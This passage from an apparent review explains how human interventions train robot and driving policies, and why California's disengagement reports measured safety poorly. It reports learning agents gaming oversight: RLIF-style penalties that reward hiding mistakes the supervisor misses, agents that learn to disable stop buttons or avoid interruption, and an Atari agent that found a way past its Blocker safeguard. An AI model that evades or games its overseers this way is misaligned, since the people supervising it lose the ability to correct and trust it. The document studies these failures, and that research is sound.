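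The 14.6% covers only the training runs that used the finished helper, and some of the human work happened earlier. The memory contains recoveries from past intervention episodes, and the progress estimate comes from recorded successes and failures.

### Person, helper and policy

UniIntervene++ learns how to divide control while the policy is still training. At each decision, a scheduler chooses among the policy, the helper that follows a demonstration and the helper that runs a task program. The scheduler learns from the reward that follows each choice, minus a penalty for using either helper. A person can override all three.

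A scheduler like this could keep choosing a reliable helper and rarely test whether the policy has improved. Lin, Deng and colleagues therefore reserve regular stretches when the policy must act without automated help. The policy passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path while staying close to it, or completes the task. After several passes in a row, the stretches get longer.

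Averages over the five tasks show why people steered so much less than with HIL-SERL in the same experiments:

| System | Person | Automated help | Policy | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 0% | 46.0% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 55.3% | 44.0% | 89.7% |

The policy was in control for almost the same share of training in both systems, so nearly all of the reduction in human steering came from replacing the person with automated help. If both systems had earned the same reward over the same number of steps, the return on human effort would be about 70 times higher with UniIntervene++, although the final policies' success rates differ by only 6 points.

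These averages cover whole training runs, but the division of control can change a lot during a run. In a task where the robot moves a ring from one place to another, the policy's share of the time not under human control rose from 36% to 91%, and its success rate, tested at several points during training, rose from zero to 88%. The policy's share is more informative here than the human's, because people steered for only 0.30% of the run even though the policy never succeeded at the start.

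The ring run was also the longest, at 131 minutes, so people steered for about 24 seconds of it. If somebody had to be ready to take over throughout, the run still took more than two hours of their attention. Somebody also had to write the program for the task. When Lin, Deng and colleagues removed that program, the trained policy never succeeded on either task they tried, ring transfer or towel folding. An hour spent writing such a program can save many hours of steering, but the intervention ratio and the return on human effort don't count it.

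## Does a policy trained to avoid correction stay safe once the person leaves?

Supervisors can often see that a robot is going wrong more easily than they can correct it. Their decision to take over can therefore be useful even when the correction is clumsy, and several algorithms turn that decision into a penalty. The intervention rate is then part of what training optimises as well as a measure of the result. A low rate may mean that the policy behaves well, or only that it avoids whatever makes the supervisor react.

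### Three penalties for a takeover

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, proposed the simplest version. Their algorithm has no task reward. Each step earns

$$r(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the supervisor steps in at step } t+1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$. The objective rewards only the absence of interventions. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a takeover 100 steps away costs 0.37 instead of 1, so the policy also gains by postponing one.

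Luo, Dong and colleagues explain the idea with a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, while one penalized for the intervention can learn to avoid that situation, because the penalty spreads back to earlier steps.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained a simulated car with a method called HACO, which also has no reward from the environment. The policy maximises

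$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)\,\big]$$

The first term, $Q$, is high for actions like those the human chose in takeovers and low for the actions the human overrode. The second encourages the policy to vary its actions wherever the human lets it drive. The third, $Q^{\text{int}}$, is the expected discounted cost of future interventions. A takeover costs

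$$C = 1 - \cos(a_{\text{policy}}, a_{\text{human}})$$

at its first step and nothing afterwards. The cost is 0 if the two actions point in the same direction and 2 if they are opposite. It ignores how strong they are, so a car that brakes gently when the human brakes hard pays nothing. A long takeover also costs no more than a short one.

WHIRL, the system with which Yin and colleagues trained their robot hand in 2026, predicts takeovers. A network outputs $\hat{p}$, the probability that the operator will be in control at the next step, and learns it from the pedal records by minimising

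$$-\big[\,i \log \hat{p} + (1-i)\log(1-\hat{p})\,\big]$$

where $i$ is 1 if the operator did take over and 0 if not. An extra term in training then pushes the policy towards actions with a high value of

$$J = \hat{r} - \hat{d} - 0.4\,\hat{p} - u$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the predicted task reward, $\hat{d}$ is the predicted probability that the episode ends, and $u$ measures how much several networks disagree about what will happen next. A success is worth 10 and any other step is worth −0.01, so a rise of 4 percentage points in the chance of immediate success outweighs the certainty of a takeover.

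Yin and colleagues kept $\hat{p}$ out of the value function. They argue that it reflects the operator's habits and attention as well as real risk, and that subtracting it from the reward could make the policy avoid harmless movements. They may also need to recalibrate the system for an operator who is much more or much less cautious.

### What goes unnoticed goes unpunished

RLIF's objective penalises an action according to how likely the supervisor is to intervene in response. Suppose an arm can insert a peg in two ways. If it pushes quickly, it scrapes the hole and damages it in 10% of attempts, but the supervisor takes over in only 2% of attempts because this looks like normal progress. If it pauses above the hole to line up the peg, it never does any damage, but the supervisor thinks it is stuck and takes over in 20% of attempts. The expected penalty is 0.02 for the quick way and 0.20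 for the careful one, so training favours the quick way, which cuts the intervention rate to a tenth but raises the damage rate from zero to 10%.

Training a policy to avoid correction therefore teaches it to behave safely only if harmful actions lead to takeovers more often than the harmless alternatives do. In the simulated tasks of Teegavarapu and colleagues, stalled progress predicted takeovers better than single bad actions did, and a supervisor who reacts that way could easily let the scraping peg pass. The problem gets worse if the supervisor's attention fades, because every missed mistake enters the training data with a reward of 0, the same as a good action.

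A policy can also avoid mistakes by doing nothing useful. When Li and colleagues replaced HACO's cost with a fixed cost of 1 per intervention, the trained car stayed at its starting point and never completed a test drive. They attribute this to human reaction time. The supervisor takes over a moment late, when the car may already be correcting itself, so the fixed cost penalises a good action. The stationary car had 0.42 collisions per test episode, compared with 0.79 for the car trained with normal HACO, so it would rank as safer on collisions alone.

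### What RLIF assumes about the supervisor

Luo, Dong and colleagues prove a guarantee for RLIF under a simple model of the supervisor. The supervisor steps in with probability $\beta$ if the policy's action is worse than the supervisor's own by more than a tolerance $\delta$, and with probability $1-\beta$ otherwise. The theory requires $\beta > 0.5$.

With $\beta = 0.95$, a bad action has an expected penalty of 0.95 and a good one 0.05, so the policy learns to choose good actions. At 0.5 the penalties are equal, and the interventions carry no information about which action is better. Below 0.5, good actions have the higher expected penalty, so a policy that minimises interventions learns to make mistakes. With $\beta = 0.3$, for example, the expected penalty is 0.3 for a bad action and 0.7 for a good one.

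The threshold of 0.5 arises because the model uses one number for both kinds of error. It cannot describe a supervisor who catches 40% of bad actions and interrupts 5% of good ones, although that supervisor still gives a useful signal. The model makes a stronger assumption in treating $\beta$ as the same for every mistake in every state. A supervisor could catch 95% of mistakes overall but none of one kind, as with the scraping peg, and training would then favour that kind.

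If the assumptions hold, the trained policy's shortfall from the best possible policy has an upper limit:

$$V^* - V^{\tilde{\pi}} \;\le\; \min\big(V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\big) + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

$V^*$ is the value of the best policy, and $V^{\tilde{\pi}}$ is the value of the trained policy. $V^{\text{exp}}$ is the value of the supervisor's own steering, and $V^{\text{ref}}$ is the value of the policy the supervisor has in mind when judging the robot. The minimum means that poor steering does little harm if the supervisor's judgement is good. The last term covers mistakes too small to make the supervisor react, and $\epsilon$ measures how often the trained policy departs from the supervisor's choices. These mistakes can add up. With rewards of at most 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the best possible total is 100, and a supervisor who tolerates losses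 of up to 0.1 per action could let the policy lose 10.

Experiments with simulated supervisors agree with the theory about judgement. In one task, a two-legged figure had to walk forward, and a good reference policy scores 100. The supervisor's own steering scored only about 20. Luo, Dong and colleagues varied what determined the timing of the interventions:

| What decides when the supervisor steps in | Score of the trained policy |
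|---|---|
| A good judge of actions | 103 |
| A mediocre judge | 67 |
| A poor judge | 34 |
| Chance | 19 |

With good timing, the policy became about five times as good as the person correcting it. On the same task, random timing did less harm when the supervisor was strong. The policy scored 107, compared with 109 for good timing, perhaps because the training data also contained the supervisor's own good steps. But in a task where a robot hand had to turn a pen, random timing cut success from 88% to 43% even with a strong supervisor.

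Luo, Dong and colleagues also tried RLIF with a real arm and a human operator. After about 20 minutes, the arm inserted a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 test attempts. It later learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 19 of 20 attempts. These results show that people can time their interventions well enough for such tasks, where failures are easy to see.

### Algorithms that learn to dodge or seek interruptions

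Interruptions can also bias a policy when they carry no penalty. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked which learning algorithms come to avoid interruptions, for instance by disabling the stop button, or to seek them. The answer depends on how the algorithm estimates the value of the next state. Two classic algorithms use these targets:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{executed}})$$

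Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whoever acts there, while Sarsa uses the action the robot executed, which may be the supervisor's.

Suppose a robot can work at either of two benches, only one of which a supervisor watches. At the watched bench, the robot's best action is worth 10, but half the time the supervisor replaces it with an action worth 4. Sarsa therefore values the bench at 7, while Q-learning values it at 10. If the unwatched bench is worth 8, the robot will move there under Sarsa but stay at the watched bench under Q-learning. Sarsa can also bias the robot toward supervision. If the robot's own actions are worth 2 at either bench and the supervisor's are worth 10, Sarsa values the watched bench at 6, and the robot learns to work there because it gets help.

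Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already *safely interruptible*, meaning that interruptions don't teach it to prevent or seek them. A small change gives Sarsa the same property by making its target use the action the policy would have chosen instead of the one the supervisor imposed. They also extend the result to ideal agents that no computer could run.

RLIF lacks this neutrality. Its learning algorithm is *off-policy*, like Q-learning, so it can learn about one policy while another acts. But RLIF puts interventions into the reward $r$, so the algorithm learns to avoid them. If the policy could hide a mistake or block the controls, the objective would reward that as much as better behaviour.

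Safe interruptibility also does not make a policy competent. Q-learning's estimates become accurate only for situations the agent has tried often enough, and a vigilant supervisor keeps the agent out of some situations.

### Relying on the rescue

A policy that a person always rescues early gets little experience of recovering by itself. The following example is an illustration. Two policies each get into trouble in 5 of every 100 episodes, and in 95% of these cases the supervisor takes over before the policy can try to recover:

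| Per 100 episodes | Policy that recovers badly | Policy that recovers well |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Failures with a supervisor | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| Trouble it can recover from alone | 20% | 90% |
| Failures without a supervisor | 4 | 0.5 |

Both policies need the same number of takeovers, so the intervention rate does not distinguish them. In 1,000 supervised episodes, the first would fail about twice and the second probably not at all, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the supervisor, the first would fail about 40 times and the second about 5 times. Only the few cases that the supervisor misses show how well a policy recovers, so a more vigilant supervisor makes the difference harder to see.

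Training can make a policy more dependent on the human by rewarding that dependence. In HACO, $Q$ describes the value of the human and the policy driving together. A policy trained only to maximise $Q$ can do so by driving towards the edge of the road, where the human takes over and drives well. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty term $Q^{\text{int}}$, the car learned to drive straight at the edge, and it left the road every time they tested it without a human. A penalty for interventions can therefore teach a policy to be more independent, although it can also teach it to hide mistakes. In this case, the intervention rate would have revealed the problem, because the human had to take over all the time.

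Intervening less often does not always solve the problem. Li and colleagues also asked human subjects to take over rarely but drive for a long time each time. The resulting policy reached its destination in 40% of tests, compared with 83% when takeovers were frequent and short. They ran the rare-takeover version once, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Short corrections may help by giving the policy more chances to continue by itself from states where it has just made a mistake.

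### A classifier in place of the person

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested a safeguard that stays in place after the person leaves. They used three Atari games and defined one catastrophe in each: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. Each can be avoided at the last moment, so the supervisor needed no particular skill at the games.

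The procedure had three stages:

1. For 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched a new agent play a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.
2. A neural network, the Blocker, learned to imitate these decisions. The researchers set it to block in doubtful cases, accepting false alarms in order to miss fewer catastrophes.
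3. The Blocker took over from the person, and the agent trained at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight from the person and then the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

In Road Runner, a learning agent found a way past an early version of the Blocker, its supervisor. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, which earns more points than the harder second level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger in this unusual position, and the death rate rose almost to the level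 without oversight. A count of blocked actions would have missed these deaths because the Blocker hadn't blocked the actions that led to them. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001.

### Penalised but no longer blocked

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that also started with a person blocking every catastrophe. After the person left, nothing blocked the agents' actions, but they still received a large penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was more than an agent could earn in a whole game. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents that never had oversight, but in all three games the rate seemed to level off above zero.

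To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker was still there to stop it. They varied whether the agent continued to learn, and whether it drew its actions at random from its probabilities or always took the likeliest one:

| Catastrophes attempted per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Draws actions at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
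| Always takes the likeliest action | 0.079 | 0 |

The normal agent, which kept learning and drew its actions at random, attempted a catastrophe about once in 83 episodes. Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was learning, but switching off learning did. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the main cause was forgetting, because an agent that avoids catastrophes rarely receives the penalty. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

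A supervisor who leaves because the agent rarely needs blocking may therefore leave just before the agent forgets. Freezing the policy prevents this forgetting but also stops the agent from adapting to anything new. These counts come from a familiar game, so they don't show how a frozen policy would behave in unfamiliar situations.

The person's time also limits this approach. Saunders and colleagues estimate the hours of supervision needed to train a Blocker as

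$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents may need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year. The less often a policy needs intervention, the longer a person has to watch to train an automatic replacement.

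### Driving without the guardian

The most direct test is to remove the supervisor and count failures. Li and colleagues did this with cars trained in one set of 50 simulated road scenes and tested in another. Their comparison included HG-DAgger, a method called IWR that also imitates human corrections but gives them more weight in training, and a reinforcement learner called SAC that trained without a human and received a penalty for collisions:

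| Driver | Collisions in all of training | Unaided success | Collisions per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30 | 83% | 0.79 |
| IWR | 77 | 64% | 3.39 |
| HG-DAgger | 38 | 4% | 2.38 |
| SAC | 2,768 | 82% | 0.73 |
| Human | – | 98% | 0.16 |

HG-DAgger had almost as few collisions in training as HACO, but its policy could hardly drive alone. The human had been keeping the car safe. HACO's policy did much better without the human, although it still had about five times as many collisions as a human driver. It was about as safe in testing as SAC, which had learned from thousands of collisions. HACO's main advantage was therefore safer and shorter training, with 30,000 steps instead of a million.

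The policy did not drive reliably on its own everywhere. In a different simulator, Li and colleagues trained HACO in one town and tested it in another, where it succeeded in only 35% of attempts. They also note that their cars still drove slowly and gave way too often after the human left, probably because the policy had learned from a human who usually slowed the car down to rescue it.

### Real robots with the help switched off

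More recent tests have used real robots. Peng and colleagues trained their four-legged robot and delivery robot for 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision. The four-legged robot then followed a walking person successfully in all 20 test trials of each situation, including sharp turns, which the person never made during training. A policy that only imitated a similar amount of human data failed every sharp-turn trial.

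In a corridor, Peng and colleagues' policy always stopped for a person who appeared suddenly, but it got past static obstacles in only 85% of trials and moving people in 90%. A collision or getting stuck counted as a failure. If failures are independent, a robot that passes each static obstacle 85% of the time has about a 52% chance of passing four in a row. Even 20 successes in 20 trials would not show that failures are rare.

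Yin and colleagues tested their robot hand with the takeover pedal disabled. They compared WHIRL with a baseline that also learned from takeovers but had no network to predict them:

| Task | Baseline, unaided | WHIRL, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick up a LEGO piece | 23 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Pick up and place an object | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Pull open a drawer | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
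| Open a drawer, put an object in and close it | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

On the first three tasks, both systems' intervention ratios fell to zero by the end of training. Without a person to intervene, the baseline still failed in 17%, 23% and 40% of attempts, while WHIRL failed in 0%, 3% and 10%. A ratio of zero therefore hid both the baseline's high failure rate and the large difference between the two systems.

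Several things could explain the gap. The ratio covered only the last five episodes, and a policy with a 60% success rate will complete five in a row about 8% of the time by chance. The operator's rule did not call for taking over when time ran out, but the test counted a timeout as a failure. Yin and colleagues also tested the version of each policy saved closest to a fixed training budget, which may have been saved before the last ratios were recorded.

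WHIRL's better results don't show that predicting takeovers made it safer without a person, because its model also predicts rewards, the next state and the end of the episode. When Yin and colleagues removed only the takeover penalty, the intervention ratio took longer to approach zero. But the success rates in the table compare WHIRL with a system that has no such model.

They also trained a policy by reinforcement learning without takeovers. It succeeded in 25, 24 and 19 of 30 attempts on the first three tasks, and in 14 and 13 of 20 on the other two. These results differ from the baseline's by at most one attempt per task. The operator's takeovers may have prevented some dropped objects during training, but they did not make the baseline better at working alone.

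## What have disengagement reports shown about self-driving cars?

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads usually put a supervisor in the driver's seat. From 2014, California required these companies to report how often the automated driving stopped because of a technical failure or a safety concern. Claims Journal (2020) described the reports as the American public's only standardised measure of the technology, although the companies that supplied the figures questioned their value. In 2026 the state replaced the reports with other data.

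### What companies had to count

Under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, a switch out of autonomous mode counted as a disengagement in three cases:

- The car or its driver detected a failure of the autonomous technology.
- Safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately.
- In a car without a driver, the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required someone or something to deactivate the system.

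Each company sent the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly summary. For each disengagement, the summary had to give the type of road, explain the cause in plain language, and state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. The summary also had to list the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month.

These reports left out a lot of driving. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), companies did not have to include simulations, driving on private roads, tests in other states or driver-assistance systems. They also did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which a company needs once it moves from testing to regular service.

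Companies decided for themselves which takeovers safe operation had "required", as The Robot Report noted in its coverage of the 2023 figures. The California DMV gave them some reason to read the rule narrowly. Waymo's report for 2016, quoted in WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition on Every Single Metric*, cites the DMV's explanation that the definition was meant to exclude "common or routine" disengagements. But the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Companies could therefore easily have counted disengagements differently.

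### Three companies in 2025

The last full set of reports covers December 2024 to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog (2026), a campaign group, calculated these figures from the DMV's data:

| Company | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Nuro had averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement the year before. Uber plans to use Nuro's technology in its robotaxis, and Consumer Watchdog presented the drop as evidence that the cars were not ready. But the DMV states that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

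Zoox's average is based on only 20 disengagements. If disengagements happen independently and at a steady rate, Zoox's true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles, and Waymo's from about 17,000 to 22,000. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, but reporting choices could. If Zoox had judged another 43 takeovers (one every 28,000 miles) to be necessary for safety, its average would have been the same as Waymo's.

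The companies may also have given their test drivers different instructions, driven on different roads and tested software at different stages of development. Nuro drove 25% fewer miles in 2025 than in 2024 but reported more than twice as many disengagements. Its software may have become worse, or the company may have been testing a new vehicle or driving in harder places as it prepared a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. Readers can't tell from the yearly average which of these caused the increase.

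Even a single company's average can be misleading over time. Waymo's average rose from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement in the reports discussed in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). It reached 29,945 miles in the year to November 2020, according to *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021). In 2025 it was down to 19,234. On these figures, Waymo's cars needed their drivers about one and a half times as often in 2025 as in 2020.

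An average can fall like this while the car improves. The following example is an illustration:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per disengagement on motorways | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Miles per disengagement in the city centre | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of miles in the city centre | 10% | 50% |
| Miles per disengagement overall | 26,300 | 18,200 |

The car now drives twice as far between disengagements on both kinds of road, but its overall average has dropped by 31% because it drives more in the city centre. A company could likewise raise its average by avoiding the city centre, without improving its car. The reports gave the type of road for each disengagement, but companies reported their miles by car and month, so nobody could use the reports to calculate a separate rate for each type of road.

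### A better figure without a safer car

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that treating the disengagement rate as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. The count includes false alarms, such as when the driver finds the ride uncomfortable, and leaves out missed interventions. Publishing the rate also gives companies a reason to lower it instead of improving safety.

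The test driver's instructions are one way to do this. Suppose a car meets 100 doubtful situations in a million miles, and 5 of them would end in a collision if nobody took over. One company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and another tells them to wait until they are sure:

| Per million miles | Take over when in doubt | Wait until sure |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | 100 | 20 |
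| Collisions prevented | 5 | 4 |
| Collisions | 0 | 1 |
| Miles per disengagement | 10,000 | 50,000 |

The company with the cautious drivers has no collisions, but its published figure is five times worse. It could also report 50,000 miles per disengagement by deciding afterwards that 80 of the takeovers were unnecessary. That would be much safer than telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, but the published figure would then depend on the company's own analysis of what would have happened without the takeovers.

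A company could also improve its figure by testing new software in another state first, or by choosing quieter roads. Both may be sensible ways to run a test programme. Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue that the measure rewards such choices, but they do not show that any company made them to improve its figure.

The same problem occurs when engineers design rewards for a learning algorithm. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars. At least 13 rewarded behaviour that usually goes along with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A car that learns to avoid lane changes may stay in its lane when it should move away from a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues warn that strongly optimising such a measure can make overall performance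 worse, even if the two were closely related at first. Fewer disengagements also usually go along with better driving, but this may stop being true once a company tries to reduce them.

### Replaying a takeover in simulation

To find out whether a takeover prevented a collision, one has to estimate what the car would have done without it. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo does this:

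1. The simulation starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement. It runs the car's software on the recorded sensor data to work out where the car would have gone over the next few seconds.
2. Engineers check whether this simulated path overlaps at any moment with the recorded position of another vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian.
3. If it does, the simulation replaces the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
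4. If the two still touch, engineers estimate the severity of the impact from its speed and angle and from what the car hit.

The third step is necessary because the other road users were reacting to the test driver. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and takes over to keep up speed. In the simulation, the car continues to brake. The recorded vehicle behind it never slowed down, so it appears to hit the car from behind, although a real driver would probably have braked.

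Waymo used the software version that was running on the car at the time of each disengagement. A newer version might have avoided more of the collisions, but Schwall and colleagues point out that its development had already drawn on those disengagements, so testing it on them could be misleading.

The replays covered 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with test drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation. Since 27 did lead to contact, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements in total:

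| Event | Number | Average distance between events |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement for any reason | more than 27,000 | less than 226 miles |
| Disengagement followed by contact in simulation | 27 | 226,000 miles |
| Simulated contact expected to set off an airbag | 5 | 1.2 million miles |

Waymo averaged 29,945 miles per disengagement in California in 2020, more than 100 times the Arizona figure. The roads were different, but most of the gap probably comes from how disengagements were defined. Schwall and colleagues counted every switch out of autonomous mode, only a tiny fraction of which involved safety, and they note that California's definition is narrower.

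The replay provides the estimates needed for a severity-weighted intervention rate. But Waymo's published results use models that give only one response to each situation, so every disengagement counts as either a certain collision or none. If each of 1,000 disengagements had a 2% chance of ending in a collision without the test driver, we would expect about 20 collisions, but simulating only the most likely outcome of each would show none. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that a probabilistic method could capture a range of human responses, but describe it as more complex.

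They also call the simulations informative but not definitive, and say future models may give different results. Waymo owns the models of human behaviour, so it is hard for outsiders to check them. A replay starts from a disengagement, so it can't find missed interventions.

### What engineers can learn from the reports

The replays also help Waymo improve its software. When a simulation shows that the car could have behaved better, engineers use it to develop and test a change. They also add each disengagement to a library of situations for testing later versions. A takeover that prevented no collision can still be useful, for instance if it shows that the car brakes too hard for pedestrians who are not crossing.

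Zhao, Salako and colleagues agree that disengagements can be valuable in this way. Many are near misses, which engineers can study to correct faults before they cause an accident. For this purpose, the recorded reason and place of each disengagement matter more than the total number, as with the repeated takeovers of the mail vehicle between the bollards in San Diego.

A company's trend over time can also be informative if its routes, instructions to drivers and definition of a disengagement stay the same. The Robot Report put Zoox's average at 160 miles per disengagement in an early set of reports. By 2025 the average was almost 380 times as high. Changes in routes and reporting could account for part of the increase, but the cars very likely improved a great deal as well.

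Zhao, Salako and colleagues fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's reported disengagements and used them to predict future ones. They recommend such forecasts for planning road tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe enough. Even if a car improves over the long term, a single software update can make it worse. A forecast based on earlier versions will then be too optimistic until new failures appear in the data, and inattentive test drivers could delay that further.

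### Crashes without a test driver

Crash counts from cars with test drivers have a weakness similar to that of disengagement counts, because the drivers prevent some crashes. In the Arizona data, Waymo's cars had 20 actual contacts with other road users or objects, including minor ones and one involving a driverless car. The simulations added 27 more that would have happened without the test drivers, so the actual count left out more than half of the total.

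Testing the simulations directly requires cars with nobody at the wheel. At the time, Waymo had driven 65,000 driverless miles in the area and had one collision, when another vehicle hit its car from behind. The combined rate of actual and simulated contacts implies about 0.5 contacts over that distance, so one collision is too little evidence to tell whether the simulations were accurate.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit that car insurers fund. Companies have to tell the federal government about many minor incidents that a human driver would never report to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of driverless incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. Across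 all the highly automated vehicles in the study, they considered only 22% of crash involvements to be reportable or possibly reportable.

| Crash involvements per million miles | Driverless Waymo cars compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |

Waymo's driverless cars would have about 32 such crashes over a distance in which human drivers had 100. The comparison is inexact because Waymo's count covers crashes that should have been reported, while the human count covers only those the police recorded. People don't report every crash, so human drivers may look somewhat safer than they are. But the researchers may have misjudged some of the written descriptions, and they relied partly on Waymo for its mileage.

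These results apply only to the driverless cars in the study. Waymo presumably removes the driver first in places where its cars perform well, so the same software might do worse elsewhere. The study also gives no comparable crash rates for Zoox or Nuro, so it can't show whether the three companies rank in the same order by crashes as by disengagements.

A company's disengagement figures are weak evidence of how often its cars crash. Waymo's average of 19,234 miles between disengagements was worse than in 2020 and less than a third of Zoox's, yet its driverless cars crashed much less often than human drivers. The disengagement figures come mostly from tests with a driver who can take over, while the crash study covers cars without one.

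As a company replaces its test drivers with driverless service, its most reliable driving may disappear from the disengagement reports. Suppose it gets a deployment permit for the districts where its cars do best and keeps testing with drivers in a new city. Its reported average will then come mainly from the new city and may get worse because the company succeeded elsewhere. This may partly explain the decline in Waymo's figures since 2020, although the yearly totals can't confirm it.

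Combining driverless test miles with supervised ones can make a company's average look better even if the software is the same. A driverless test could still have a disengagement under the old rule, but there was no test driver to take over as a precaution. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports 3,945,171 miles with a safety driver and 552,895 without one for the year to November 2024.

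### What replaced the reports

The state approved its new rules on 28 April 2026, and the DMV announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Officials had concluded that disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because the reports mixed system failures with routine and cautious decisions.

The DMV had also drafted, then deleted, a broader version of the old report (California DMV, *Express Terms*, 2026). It would have required monthly reports and counted every takeover that the test driver considered appropriate, except for planned tests and takeovers at the edge of the permitted area. Companies collectively opposed any expansion, arguing that other measures were more directly connected with safety, and the DMV agreed.

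What a company now has to report depends on its permit, as the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains:

| Permit | Main reports |
|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | collisions, hard braking, miles, takeovers after a system failure |
| Driverless testing | collisions, hard braking, miles, immobilised vehicles |
| Deployment | collisions, miles, immobilised vehicles, and takeovers after a system failure in cars that still need a person ready to drive |

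Collision reports became mandatory immediately. Monthly reports on the other test data began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports on deployed cars were due by 30 September. Since 1 July, police have also been able to issue a notice when a car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must forward the notice to the DMV.

A company must still report a takeover when the test driver responds to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably, even if its simulations predict that no collision would have followed. But the company has to decide what counts as a malfunction. If all the equipment is working and the software misjudges a cyclist's path, one company might report the takeover and another might not.

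Hard-braking reports leave less room for judgement because they don't depend on how nervous the test driver is. A company must report an event when the automated system cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second and brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. But the rule covers only roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, so it leaves out emergency stops on slower streets. A company that tried only to reduce the number of these events could also make its cars brake too gently, and regulators would need collision reports to detect the problem.

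### Help from a distance

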